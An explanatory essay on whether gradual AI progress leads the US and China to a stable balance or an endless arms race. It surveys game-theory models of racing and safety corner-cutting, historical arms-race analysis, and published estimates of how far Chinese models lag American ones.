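# Does gradual AI progress lead to a stable balance between rival states or a permanent arms race?

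## What is the dispute about?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and US officials routinely describe the field as a race between them. Analysts disagree about where the rivalry leads. One camp holds that AI improves in small, visible steps and that no single step gives either country a permanent lead, so the two can stay roughly level and manage their rivalry, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. The other camp answers that a race without an end can still go badly. A country a few months ahead might use that time to cripple its rival, the hazards of building ever stronger systems may accumulate, and governments struggle to agree on where to stop when there is no obvious stopping point.

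The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which are programs that companies train on enormous amounts of text, code and images until they can write, reason and carry out long tasks on their own. American firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build the strongest ones, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China are some months behind. Training and running these models takes specialised chips in large data centres, known as compute, and the American lead in compute is much wider. Colin Kahl, who headed policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, wrote in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American firms have roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent. Since 2022 Washington has tried to preserve that gap with export controls on advanced chips, though not consistently. In December 2025 President Trump announced that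 approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, the second most powerful chip that the American firm Nvidia makes.

### The terms

Continuous progress means capability that rises in many small steps, so that each system is only somewhat better than the last. It can still be fast. Suppose that capability, on some scale that matters, doubles every *d* months, and that a follower trails the leader by *L* months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). If the lag is three months and capability doubles every year, the factor is about 1.19, so the follower's system is a little worse. If capability doubles every month, still without any jumps, the same lag gives a factor of eight. Nobody has a scale this clean, and scores on standard tests certainly don't measure military usefulness in such units, but the example shows why a lag in months means little unless one knows how fast capability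 is rising.

AI progress may be speeding up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer of that year, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. His description does not require a sudden leap. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, published in May 2026, before the summer Amodei describes, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt that the process would give anyone a lasting lead. They argue that returns to technology usually diminish, that chips and electricity run short, and that competitors would catch up once their own systems entered the same cycle.

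In this debate, a finish line is a level of AI capability that would settle the competition for good once any competitor reached it. It is usually taken to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. A finish line differs from a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, explains in his *2025 letter* (2025) how people in Silicon Valley imagine a superintelligence providing such an advantage. It might disable an adversary's command systems by cyberattack, or improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up with its owner's science.

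A country can cross a major technological threshold without gaining a permanent advantage. Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. A country might also gain a decisive advantage without crossing any threshold, because progress was fast and its rival was behind. That advantage would probably be temporary. Strategists use the term "window" for the limited period in which a leader could use its advantage decisively before rivals catch up.

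How much a temporary lead matters depends on what the leader is willing to do with it, as even people who doubt that the race has a finish line concede. Wang thinks the United States would not keep a monopoly on superintelligence unless the advantage proved decisive immediately. Graylin thinks a lead could disappear within weeks or months unless its owner was ready to launch an untested system in an all-out first strike. For Arbel and Tokson, the only lasting way to win would be to conquer the rival, destroy its capacity for AI research and monitor it permanently, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission. They call unleashing a superweapon on a peaceful competitor a moral abomination, and presumably few politicians who talk about winning have this in mind. Still, the argument leaves open the possibility that a leader could end the contest, though only by doing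 something monstrous.

An arms race is a competitive build-up in which each side's effort is largely a response to the other's. Much AI investment doesn't fit this definition. Graylin describes a Chinese industry whose companies fight one another for survival far more than they coordinate against America, and American labs need to impress investors regardless of what Beijing does. He sorts AI competition into four kinds: a simple race to a benchmark; an arms race, which relies on secrecy and denial; an innovation race, which can have many winners; and a platform race, which is won by getting others to build on your system. In his account, Washington invests heavily in the simple race and the arms race, while China increasingly competes in the innovation and platform races.

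A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. The standard analysis is the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 article, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, which argues that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds security flaws in a country's own networks so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in someone else's.

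### The argument for balance

Put as numbered premises, the case for a stable balance goes as follows.

1. AI progress is gradual.
2. Rivals can see it happening.
3. No threshold ends the contest.
4. Followers can match what leaders achieve.
5. So the stakes at any one moment stay limited, and the rivals can manage their competition.

Graylin comes closest to holding all five. He describes AI development as a continuous process with many dimensions, and AGI as a changing ecosystem that competitors will replicate, not the static superweapon that others picture. He writes that the United States and China can see each other's actions and words. He also sees models becoming a commodity. The Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year were, at release, within a few percent of the best American systems at about a tenth of the price. He concludes that decisive advantage may be a mirage and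 that both governments have more to fear from hackers and terrorists with strong models, which gives them something to talk about. But he also says that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before the company became famous in January 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals can see what is coming.

Kahl reaches a similar conclusion in Foreign Affairs, but his argument doesn't depend on smooth progress. He argues that the competition has several parts: the most advanced models, compute, influence over the technologies and standards other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in another. American firms may keep selling the most advanced AI services while cheaper Chinese technology spreads through the rest of the world and into machinery. Kahl calls this an "asymmetric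 form of AI bipolarity" and thinks it is more likely than a decisive victory for either country.

Wang relies most on the fourth premise. He argues that Chinese laboratories are behind, but not by years, and would probably follow closely if American ones reached superintelligence. He also gives reasons to expect Chinese laboratories to keep pursuing American ones. A large share of the researchers at top American laboratories took their degrees at Chinese universities, and some may go home. China's electricity generating capacity grew from a third of America's in 2000 to more than two and a half times America's by 2024.

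Someone could accept the first four premises and still reject the fifth. The conclusion holds only if progress is slow enough that a short lag leaves a small gap in capability, the hazards stay tolerable when added up over many years, and governments want to manage the rivalry and can find terms for doing so. Most of the serious disagreement is about these unstated conditions.

### Where the opponents part ways

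The Trump administration rejects the third premise, at least in its language. In his signed epigraph to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called winning the race "non-negotiable" in the White House announcement of the plan. Arbel and Tokson note that the plan invokes the space race, which had a clear finish. When a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down, he replied that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

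The plan's stated reasons are more modest than its slogans. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This describes market leadership, and a country that must maintain its dominance has not won a final victory.

The harder version took hold in Washington earlier, under President Biden. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to ideas that became popular after ChatGPT's release: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. People who believe this deny both that progress is gradual and that the race has no end. Wang observes that export controls look much more sensible on these assumptions. It would hardly matter if the controls pushed Chinese firms to invent their own chips, because the competition would be over within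 years.

Amodei disputes that followers will keep up whatever the leader does and that the stakes of being behind are limited, and his argument does not require the race to have a finish line. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes at length his warning that a Chinese lead would put projects tied to the Communist Party in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. His remedies include tighter controls on chips, on the theft of model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model) and on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Done well, he argued, these would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years, "the window when AI becomes geopolitically most important", as Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted him. His company,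 Anthropic, takes the same position, describing the democracies' lead in compute as substantial and Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence, so that the task is to avoid squandering the lead.

In the same essay, Amodei called for slowing AI development. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek coordination with authoritarian ones. But AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026) also reported his condition that pacing "will be limited by the lead" American companies hold. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, while urging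 Washington to pursue safety coordination with China and maintain export controls.

Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the lead is in, how large it is, and how long it will last. Drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines, and a better model supplies none of these by itself. This objection is sound, because Amodei's case depends on a missing step between having the stronger model and dominating an adversary. Critics also question motives. Graylin says the loudest believers in decisive advantage are AI laboratories and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more public money. That is a reason for suspicion, but a weaker one against Amodei, because he is asking for limits on the whole industry, including his own company.

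The Chinese response to Amodei's essay illustrated the security dilemma. Within two days, the state-backed tabloid Global Times had called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). A tabloid editorial is not government policy, but its reading had some basis, since the essay proposed to slow China more than America. Bauschard argues that what Americans see as a safety cushion could look from Beijing like a closing window.

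A third group agrees that the race has no finish line and that followers catch up, but does not think this leads to a stable balance. Arbel and Tokson describe military AI as "an ongoing accumulation of dangerous capabilities". They argue that racing rewards speed over caution, pushes commanders to hand decisions to machines, and might convince a threatened state to strike before its rival finishes a new weapon. They also suspect that talk of a race helps to create one, because each government sees the other's spending as evidence of hostile intent.

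### Stable and permanent at once

People who reject the word "race" can still expect a long and expensive competition. Kahl's essay in Foreign Affairs tells Americans to adapt to a longer contest while engaging China on shared risks. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which he wrote with Jim Mitre, describes five races instead of one: innovation, national security, the wider economy, the global technology market, and a race to the bottom on safety that both countries should want to avoid. Wang wants the United States to "win the AI future", which would involve building power stations and reviving manufacturing. Graylin puts American technology firms' spending commitments at more than $800 billion a year for 2025 to 2027.

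How much it matters to be first also depends on the kind of conflict one thinks is under way. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen argues that the order in which countries got the atomic bomb mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that it is less clear that coming second, or even fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War.

The Cold War also shows that a stable balance and a permanent arms race can exist at the same time. A balance is stable when neither side can gain much by attacking or racing ahead, and an arms race is permanent when nothing ends the build-up. Washington and Moscow deterred each other for decades while they kept designing new weapons. If no threshold ends the AI contest, neither side can win outright or stop competing. The two countries could match each other year after year, at great expense, until one side's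 lead grows large enough to exploit or one side becomes frightened enough to strike.

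## Does the lack of a finish line weaken the incentive to race?

In most formal models, the lack of a finish line weakens the incentive to race, but less directly than one might expect. A prize that comes every year can be worth as much as a prize that comes once, and rivals will spend accordingly, even though nobody can lose everything in one day. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, helps to work out what a finish line changes.

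### What rivals spend

The usual model of a rivalry in which neither side recovers its effort is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. Two rivals spend efforts *x* and *y*, and the one spending *x* wins a prize *V* with probability *x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*). The exponent *r*, called the decisiveness of the contest, measures how strongly a small edge in effort raises the chance of winning. A rival who spends 10 percent more than the other wins 52.4 percent of the time if *r* is 1 and 54.8 percent if *r* is 2.

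Each rival adds effort until one more unit adds exactly one unit of expected prize. Equal rivals choose the same effort, which simplifies this condition to *rV*/(4*x*) = 1, so each puts in *rV*/4. The solution holds up to *r* = 2, where their combined effort equals the value of the prize and neither can expect a profit. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) covers more rivals and higher values of *r*, and shows that competition always uses up the full value of the prize when *r* is 2 or more.

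In a race with a finish line, a single prize of 1,000 with *r* = 2 leads each rival to spend 500. In a race without one, a prize of 100 that comes up every year, with *r* = 1, leads each to spend 25 a year. If a payoff next year is worth 0.9 of the same payoff today (a discount factor of 0.9), that spending is worth 250 today. Each rival therefore spends half as much in the endless race, but only because the example gave it a lower *r*. Duration by itself makes no difference, because 100 a year is also worth 1,000 today, so the totals are identical when *r* is the same.

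The example gives both prizes the same value, but if coming first brought permanent dominance, a government would presumably value it above any stream of yearly gains. It would then spend more, since spending rises in proportion to *V*. Patience increases spending in a race without a finish line, because it makes future yearly prizes worth more today. At a discount factor of 0.98, a prize of 100 every year is worth 5,000 today, and each rival commits 1,250 to winning it.

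The calculation also treats each year's prize as separate, whereas in AI this year's lead partly carries over into next year. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies rivals who fight a long series of battles for one final prize. In a tug-of-war, which a player wins by getting a set number of victories ahead, a growing lead discourages both players, because the trailing player loses hope and the leader no longer needs to try hard. Total spending then stays below the prize by a fixed margin, however large the required lead. If a trailing player can easily wipe out the lead, for instance because the prize goes to whoever first wins many battles in a row, spending climbs towards the full value of the prize. Deng and colleagues link this to the Red Queen effect, in which competitors run hard just to stay where they are.

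Their contests do end eventually, so they describe a distant finish line rather than the lack of one. Even so, the result is a problem for the argument for balance. That argument relies on followers being able to catch up, but in these contests the prospect of catching up keeps both sides spending.

### Holding back in a game that continues

The lack of a finish line more clearly helps with restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either holds back or races. Both get *R* if both hold back and *P* if both race. If only one races, that player gets *T*, the highest payoff, and the other gets the lowest. Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so in a single round both race, although both would prefer *R* to *P*.

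Suppose instead that the game goes on indefinitely, and that each side holds back until it discovers the other cheating, after which it races for ever. Write δ for the discount factor and *k* for the number of rounds before anyone detects the cheating. Holding back is worth *R*/(1−δ). Cheating brings *T* for *k* rounds and *P* from then on, which is worth [*T*(1−δ^*k*) + *P*δ^*k*]/(1−δ). Holding back is at least as good when

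δ^*k* ≥ (*T*−*R*)/(*T*−*P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. If the other side notices cheating after one round, cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, which is not demanding. If it takes four rounds, the requirement rises to about 0.84. Slow detection and impatience both make cooperation harder to sustain because they lower δ^*k*, the present value of one unit of payoff received when cheating is discovered.

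This arrangement fails if both sides know which round is the last. Neither can later punish the other for cheating in that round, so both race in it. Since both will race in the last round, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

The prospect of a decisive victory has a similar effect even when nobody knows when it will come. With the same payoffs, δ = 0.9 and *k* = 4, cooperation would normally hold, and permanent cooperation is worth 30. But if a cheater who stays hidden for four rounds wins outright, no punishment follows, and cheating is better than cooperating if the victory is worth more than about 19.5 at the time it comes. A victory worth only two-thirds as much as continued cooperation can therefore break the deal, because the cheater has already collected four rounds of *T*.

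A random end that neither side can bring about by cheating does less harm to cooperation. If each round carries a 10 percent chance that the game stops, a discount factor of 0.9 effectively becomes 0.81. That is high enough to deter cheating when detection takes one round, but too low when it takes four.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written for the research organisation RAND. They start with a single choice between a careful pace and an accelerated one. Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. Two countries moving at the same pace each have a 50 percent chance of arriving first, and a careful country facing an accelerating rival has a 30 percent chance. Accelerating against a careful rival then raises a country's chance from 50 to 70 percent,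 which is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. If the added danger of a rushed AGI lowers each country's expected payoff by less than 16, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it lowers the payoff by more, each country prefers to be careful as long as the other is careful too.

They then let the countries choose over many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each. Suppose the added danger does 10 units of harm, which leaves a net gain of 6 from accelerating, and that before AGI arrives, careful development yields one unit more per round than rushing. If each country has to pick one pace and stick to it, restraint holds only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below one in seven. This condition is looser if the countries can retaliate. As the chance per round shrinks towards zero, restraint can then last whenever the countries do better before AGI arrives if they are all careful than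 if they all rush.

This is probably the best formal support for the claim that a missing finish line calms a rivalry. However, Abraham and colleagues find that threats of punishment work only if countries can tell when a rival is accelerating. They also treat the payoffs of a cautious strategy as known, but nobody knows whether careful AI development would bring greater benefits each year than rushing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, adds risks that accumulate along the way and finds that these could also create conditions for cooperation.

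### Cutting corners

A rival can also get ahead by taking fewer safety precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the best-known model of that choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1−*s*.

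A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1−*e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 it is as good as the team's own. A high μ means that capability largely decides the race and that skimping on precautions gains little.

Suppose that *n* teams compete and none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *seε*/μ. The reduction also makes the team's own victory more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n* because it wins one time in *n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety.

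If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take big risks. Two teams at full enmity each set their safety at half their own capability, up to a maximum of 1.

Finally, suppose everyone knows everything and the best team leads the second by Δ. To draw level, the second team must set its safety Δ below the leader's. It will do so unless the leader's safety is already as low as Δ/*e*, where the extra risk outweighs the gain. The leader therefore cuts its safety to Δ/*e*, which is a larger cut when its rival is closer.

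The table gives the resulting probability of disaster for two teams, worked out from these formulas.

| μ | Enmity *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than knowledge of them. At full enmity, open knowledge of both teams' capabilities is at least as dangerous as private knowledge, because a disaster under private knowledge usually requires both teams to be weak, while under open knowledge it only requires them to be close in capability. More teams usually increase the risk. With μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk among ignorant teams rises from 50 percent with two teams to 80 percent with five.

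This is awkward for the argument for balance, which relies on rivals being close together and able to see each other. But the model has a finish line, because the game ends when one team builds the first AI. In a race with many rounds, coming second in any one of them should matter less. That amounts to lower enmity (*e*), which always reduces the danger in the model. In the table's first row, halving *e* removes the risk when no team knows anything and makes open knowledge safer than private knowledge.

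The assumption that the highest score wins for certain also matters a lot. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead models a contest in which the better performer is only more likely to win, and varies how much more likely, or how decisive performance is. Greater decisiveness usually brings greater danger. Open knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise it is safer, because a state that discovers it is far behind stops cutting corners.

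They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries kept publishing. Once the estimates narrowed, the United States spent heavily and went ahead with the first test despite fears that it might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown to be improbable. This happened during a war, so the example can't isolate the effect of decisiveness. It does suggest that rivals may not hurry toward a finish line while nobody knows how far away it is.

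*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, each state chooses whether to wait, deploy a modest version it understands, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The more a version's power exceeds its owner's understanding, the more likely a disaster that harms both states. A state that is hopelessly far behind, or doesn't much mind losing, waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. But a state that is behind, fairly capable and badly wants to win will gamble on a version it doesn't understand, because it can't win any other way. In that case, the danger falls if it catches up.

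That makes a close race safer in some rivalries and more dangerous in others, depending largely on how hostile the rivals are. China, with strong laboratories some months behind the American ones, looks more like the capable laggard, so the danger depends a good deal on how bad Beijing thinks losing would be. Stafford and colleagues also show that better safety engineering can backfire. Making the most powerful version a little safer may tempt states to deploy it when they would otherwise have used a less powerful one, an effect economists call risk compensation.

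### When states would rather stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would halt the race to superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state either races, accepting a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and takes full precautions. The result depends on how far one state leads, how predictable the race is, the winner's advantage *W*, and the harm *C* from losing control of a superintelligence. *W* and *C* matter most here. *W* runs from 0, where a state loses nothing by coming second, to 1, where the winner takes all. *C* is measured on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

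In the more predictable of the settings that Roussel and colleagues examine, their formulas imply that two equal states in a winner-takes-all race both race if *C* is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those values, each wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Cutting *W* to 0.7 lowers the bottom of that range to about 0.8. Once *W* falls below roughly 0.4, neither state would break a mutual pause even if losing control were no worse than total defeat.

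So the less there is to win by coming first, the easier it is to stop, as advocates of balance would expect. But a clear lead can prevent a mutual pause. If *W* is back at 1, *C* is 2, and one state has an 88 percent chance of winning at equal effort, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races to take advantage.

The "moratorium" in this model is closer to a careful race than to a ban, because when both states pause, one of them still wins safely and collects the prize. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that the states choose only once and that the competition stops at the first success.

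Their evidence that governments are coming to fear the technology more is also thin. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the first AI safety summit, hosted by Britain in 2023, where 28 countries signed a declaration. These show that many people worry, but not how a president would weigh catastrophe against defeat, and President Trump's talk of winning gives little sign of a high *C*.

### The stag hunt

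Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, place the superintelligence race in this range. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, a race risks war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and the erosion of liberal democracy, so both sides should prefer to cooperate if they can trust each other to do so.

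Graylin describes a similar game but denies that a decisive advantage exists. He argues that Washington treats the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma when it is closer to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, which feeds both for a month, or each can catch hares alone and eat for a week. Whoever goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In his view, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China catches hares by using ordinary AI in factories and selling it abroad.

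Cooperation looks easy with these payoffs. If a month is four weeks, hunting the stag is worthwhile for a hunter who thinks the chance of the other joining in is above one in four. But if a hunter whose partner deserts him loses the equivalent of ten weeks' food, he needs to be 79 percent sure of his partner. People who fear a Chinese lead believe they face this second set of payoffs, in which cooperating alone is ruinous.

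The analogy has a deeper problem. Because a lone hunter can't catch a stag, it assumes that no country could build superintelligence alone and profit from it, which is the very point in dispute. Graylin also uses the metaphor inconsistently in his policy advice. He recommends that both countries hunt hares first and go after the stag together later, so the cooperation that is supposed to make the game attractive comes at some unspecified date.

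He concedes that the national security side of the rivalry is better described as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is a large concession, because most of the fear is about national security. He recommends tit-for-tat there, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, and calls it mathematically optimal. But no strategy in that game is best against every opponent, and tit-for-tat works only if each player can see the other's last move and cares enough about the next one.

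### Huntington's sprints

In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) drew on history to argue that a race is less likely to end in war the longer it lasts and the more it is qualitative (inventing better weapons) rather than quantitative (building more of the existing ones). Statistical studies of arms races and war have since given mixed results, but his reasons are worth considering because they resemble the modern case for balance.

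He wrote that a quantitative race is like a marathon that ends only when somebody is exhausted. The richer and more determined state pulls ahead and rarely loses its lead, so its rival may be tempted to fight before the gap becomes hopeless. A qualitative race is like a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. For example, in 1861 France had fifteen ironclad warships built or under construction and Britain only seven, although Britain had long had the larger navy. By 1866 Britain was ahead again, with nineteen to thirteen.

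Huntington thought that laboratories working on the same problem tend to reach the same answer at about the same time. He also pointed out that a modern weapon took years to go from design to mass production, during which the secret leaked and the other side started its own programme. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen weapon ten months after the United States.

His other main reason was that adding more weapons burdens society more than replacing old ones. A buildup takes ever more money and men from civilian life, and governments have to stir up hostility to justify it, until war may seem preferable to continuing. Replacing old weapons with new ones needn't raise total spending. British naval spending fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, as ironclads displaced wooden ships. Competing to develop new weapons also involves scientists and officials more than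 the general public, so there is less popular anger to contain.

AI fits parts of this well, since new models keep displacing old ones. The production delay is a poor fit, because a company that has trained a model can immediately run as many copies as its chips allow, without years of manufacturing in which a rival might catch up. The race is also expensive, and rivals don't start each dash level, because a country's data centres carry over from one model to the next. The American lead in data centres is several times larger than its lead in models.

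Huntington suggested that if a power in a qualitative race stopped innovating and put its resources into multiplying the weapons it already had, it was probably preparing for war. This warning sign would be hard to recognise with AI, because companies use the same data centres to train the next model and to run more copies of the current one.

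## How fast do followers catch up, and does that steady the rivalry?

Chinese companies usually take about half a year to match the best American models, and this gap narrowed for most of 2026. The argument for balance depends on the gap staying short, because a government that expects to catch up within months has less reason to panic about being behind. Published estimates of the gap range from about two months to nine, though, partly because they use different measures.

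### The published figures

A handful of organisations produce most of the numbers. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score. The US government has a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro model in April. It followed this in July with its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

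Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, and Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, both express the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives both figures. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports an internal estimate by DeepSeek's researchers.

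| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023 to the end of 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity |
| AISI | The same two models, hacking tests only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
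| Stanford AI Index | Best models in March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Best models in autumn 2026 | 3 percent, down from 9 in May |
| DeepSeek researchers | Their own position in October 2026 | 3 to 6 months, or 9 if they can't distil American models |

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while companies keep closed models on their own servers. Most leading Chinese models are open and the strongest American ones are closed, so Epoch's two comparisons measure nearly the same thing.

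### Why the figures disagree

Epoch measures the lag each day by taking the best Chinese model's score and counting back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly, so a measurement made just after a Chinese release makes China look closer than it usually is.

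The measured lag also depends on the date from which it is counted. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. The best American models had stayed at around 150 from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November. Epoch counts from November, which puts Kimi K2.6 five months behind. Counting from GPT-5's release would put it eight months behind. The margin of error on Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, a range that includes the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later.

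CAISI estimates models' capabilities with item response theory, a statistical method developed for exams. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts them to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93 percent of the time if DeepSeek's model solves it half the time.

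According to DeepSeek's own results, the same model is only about two months behind. The two estimates differ mostly because they rely on different tests. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 to 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100, so those tests showed little difference between them. But CAISI also used tests that developers could not have trained on. In one, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent to DeepSeek's 44.

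The same thing happened with later models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published in July. But the *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing institutes, found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models. CAISI's findings call for some caution because it belongs to one of the competing governments, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and the British institute's figures are close to its own.

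Percentage gaps are harder to interpret than gaps in months, because they depend on where the scale starts. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 was about 4 percent below GPT-5.5, while the original GPT-4 was only 20 percent below GPT-5.5. The 4 percent was therefore about a fifth of the progress that American models had made in three years, or seven to eight months at the average pace. Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent could also equal several months.

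All the independent measurements cover models that outsiders can use, but companies have their models before they release them. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so counting from the release misses four months. Chinese companies hold models back too, though probably for less time. Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3 by about two weeks for security checks, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

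These numbers are hard to use for prediction because they measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which can differ a lot from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. Two months later, GLM-5.2 matched models from before the jump, but AISI warns that this doesn't predict when open models will make the same jump. On a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent.

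### How followers catch up

The easiest thing for a follower to learn is that a method works. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that training a model to reason at length before answering greatly improved its mathematics and code. Four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, along with the model's parameters and a description of the method. Other laboratories could then build on this work without trying the approaches that had failed.

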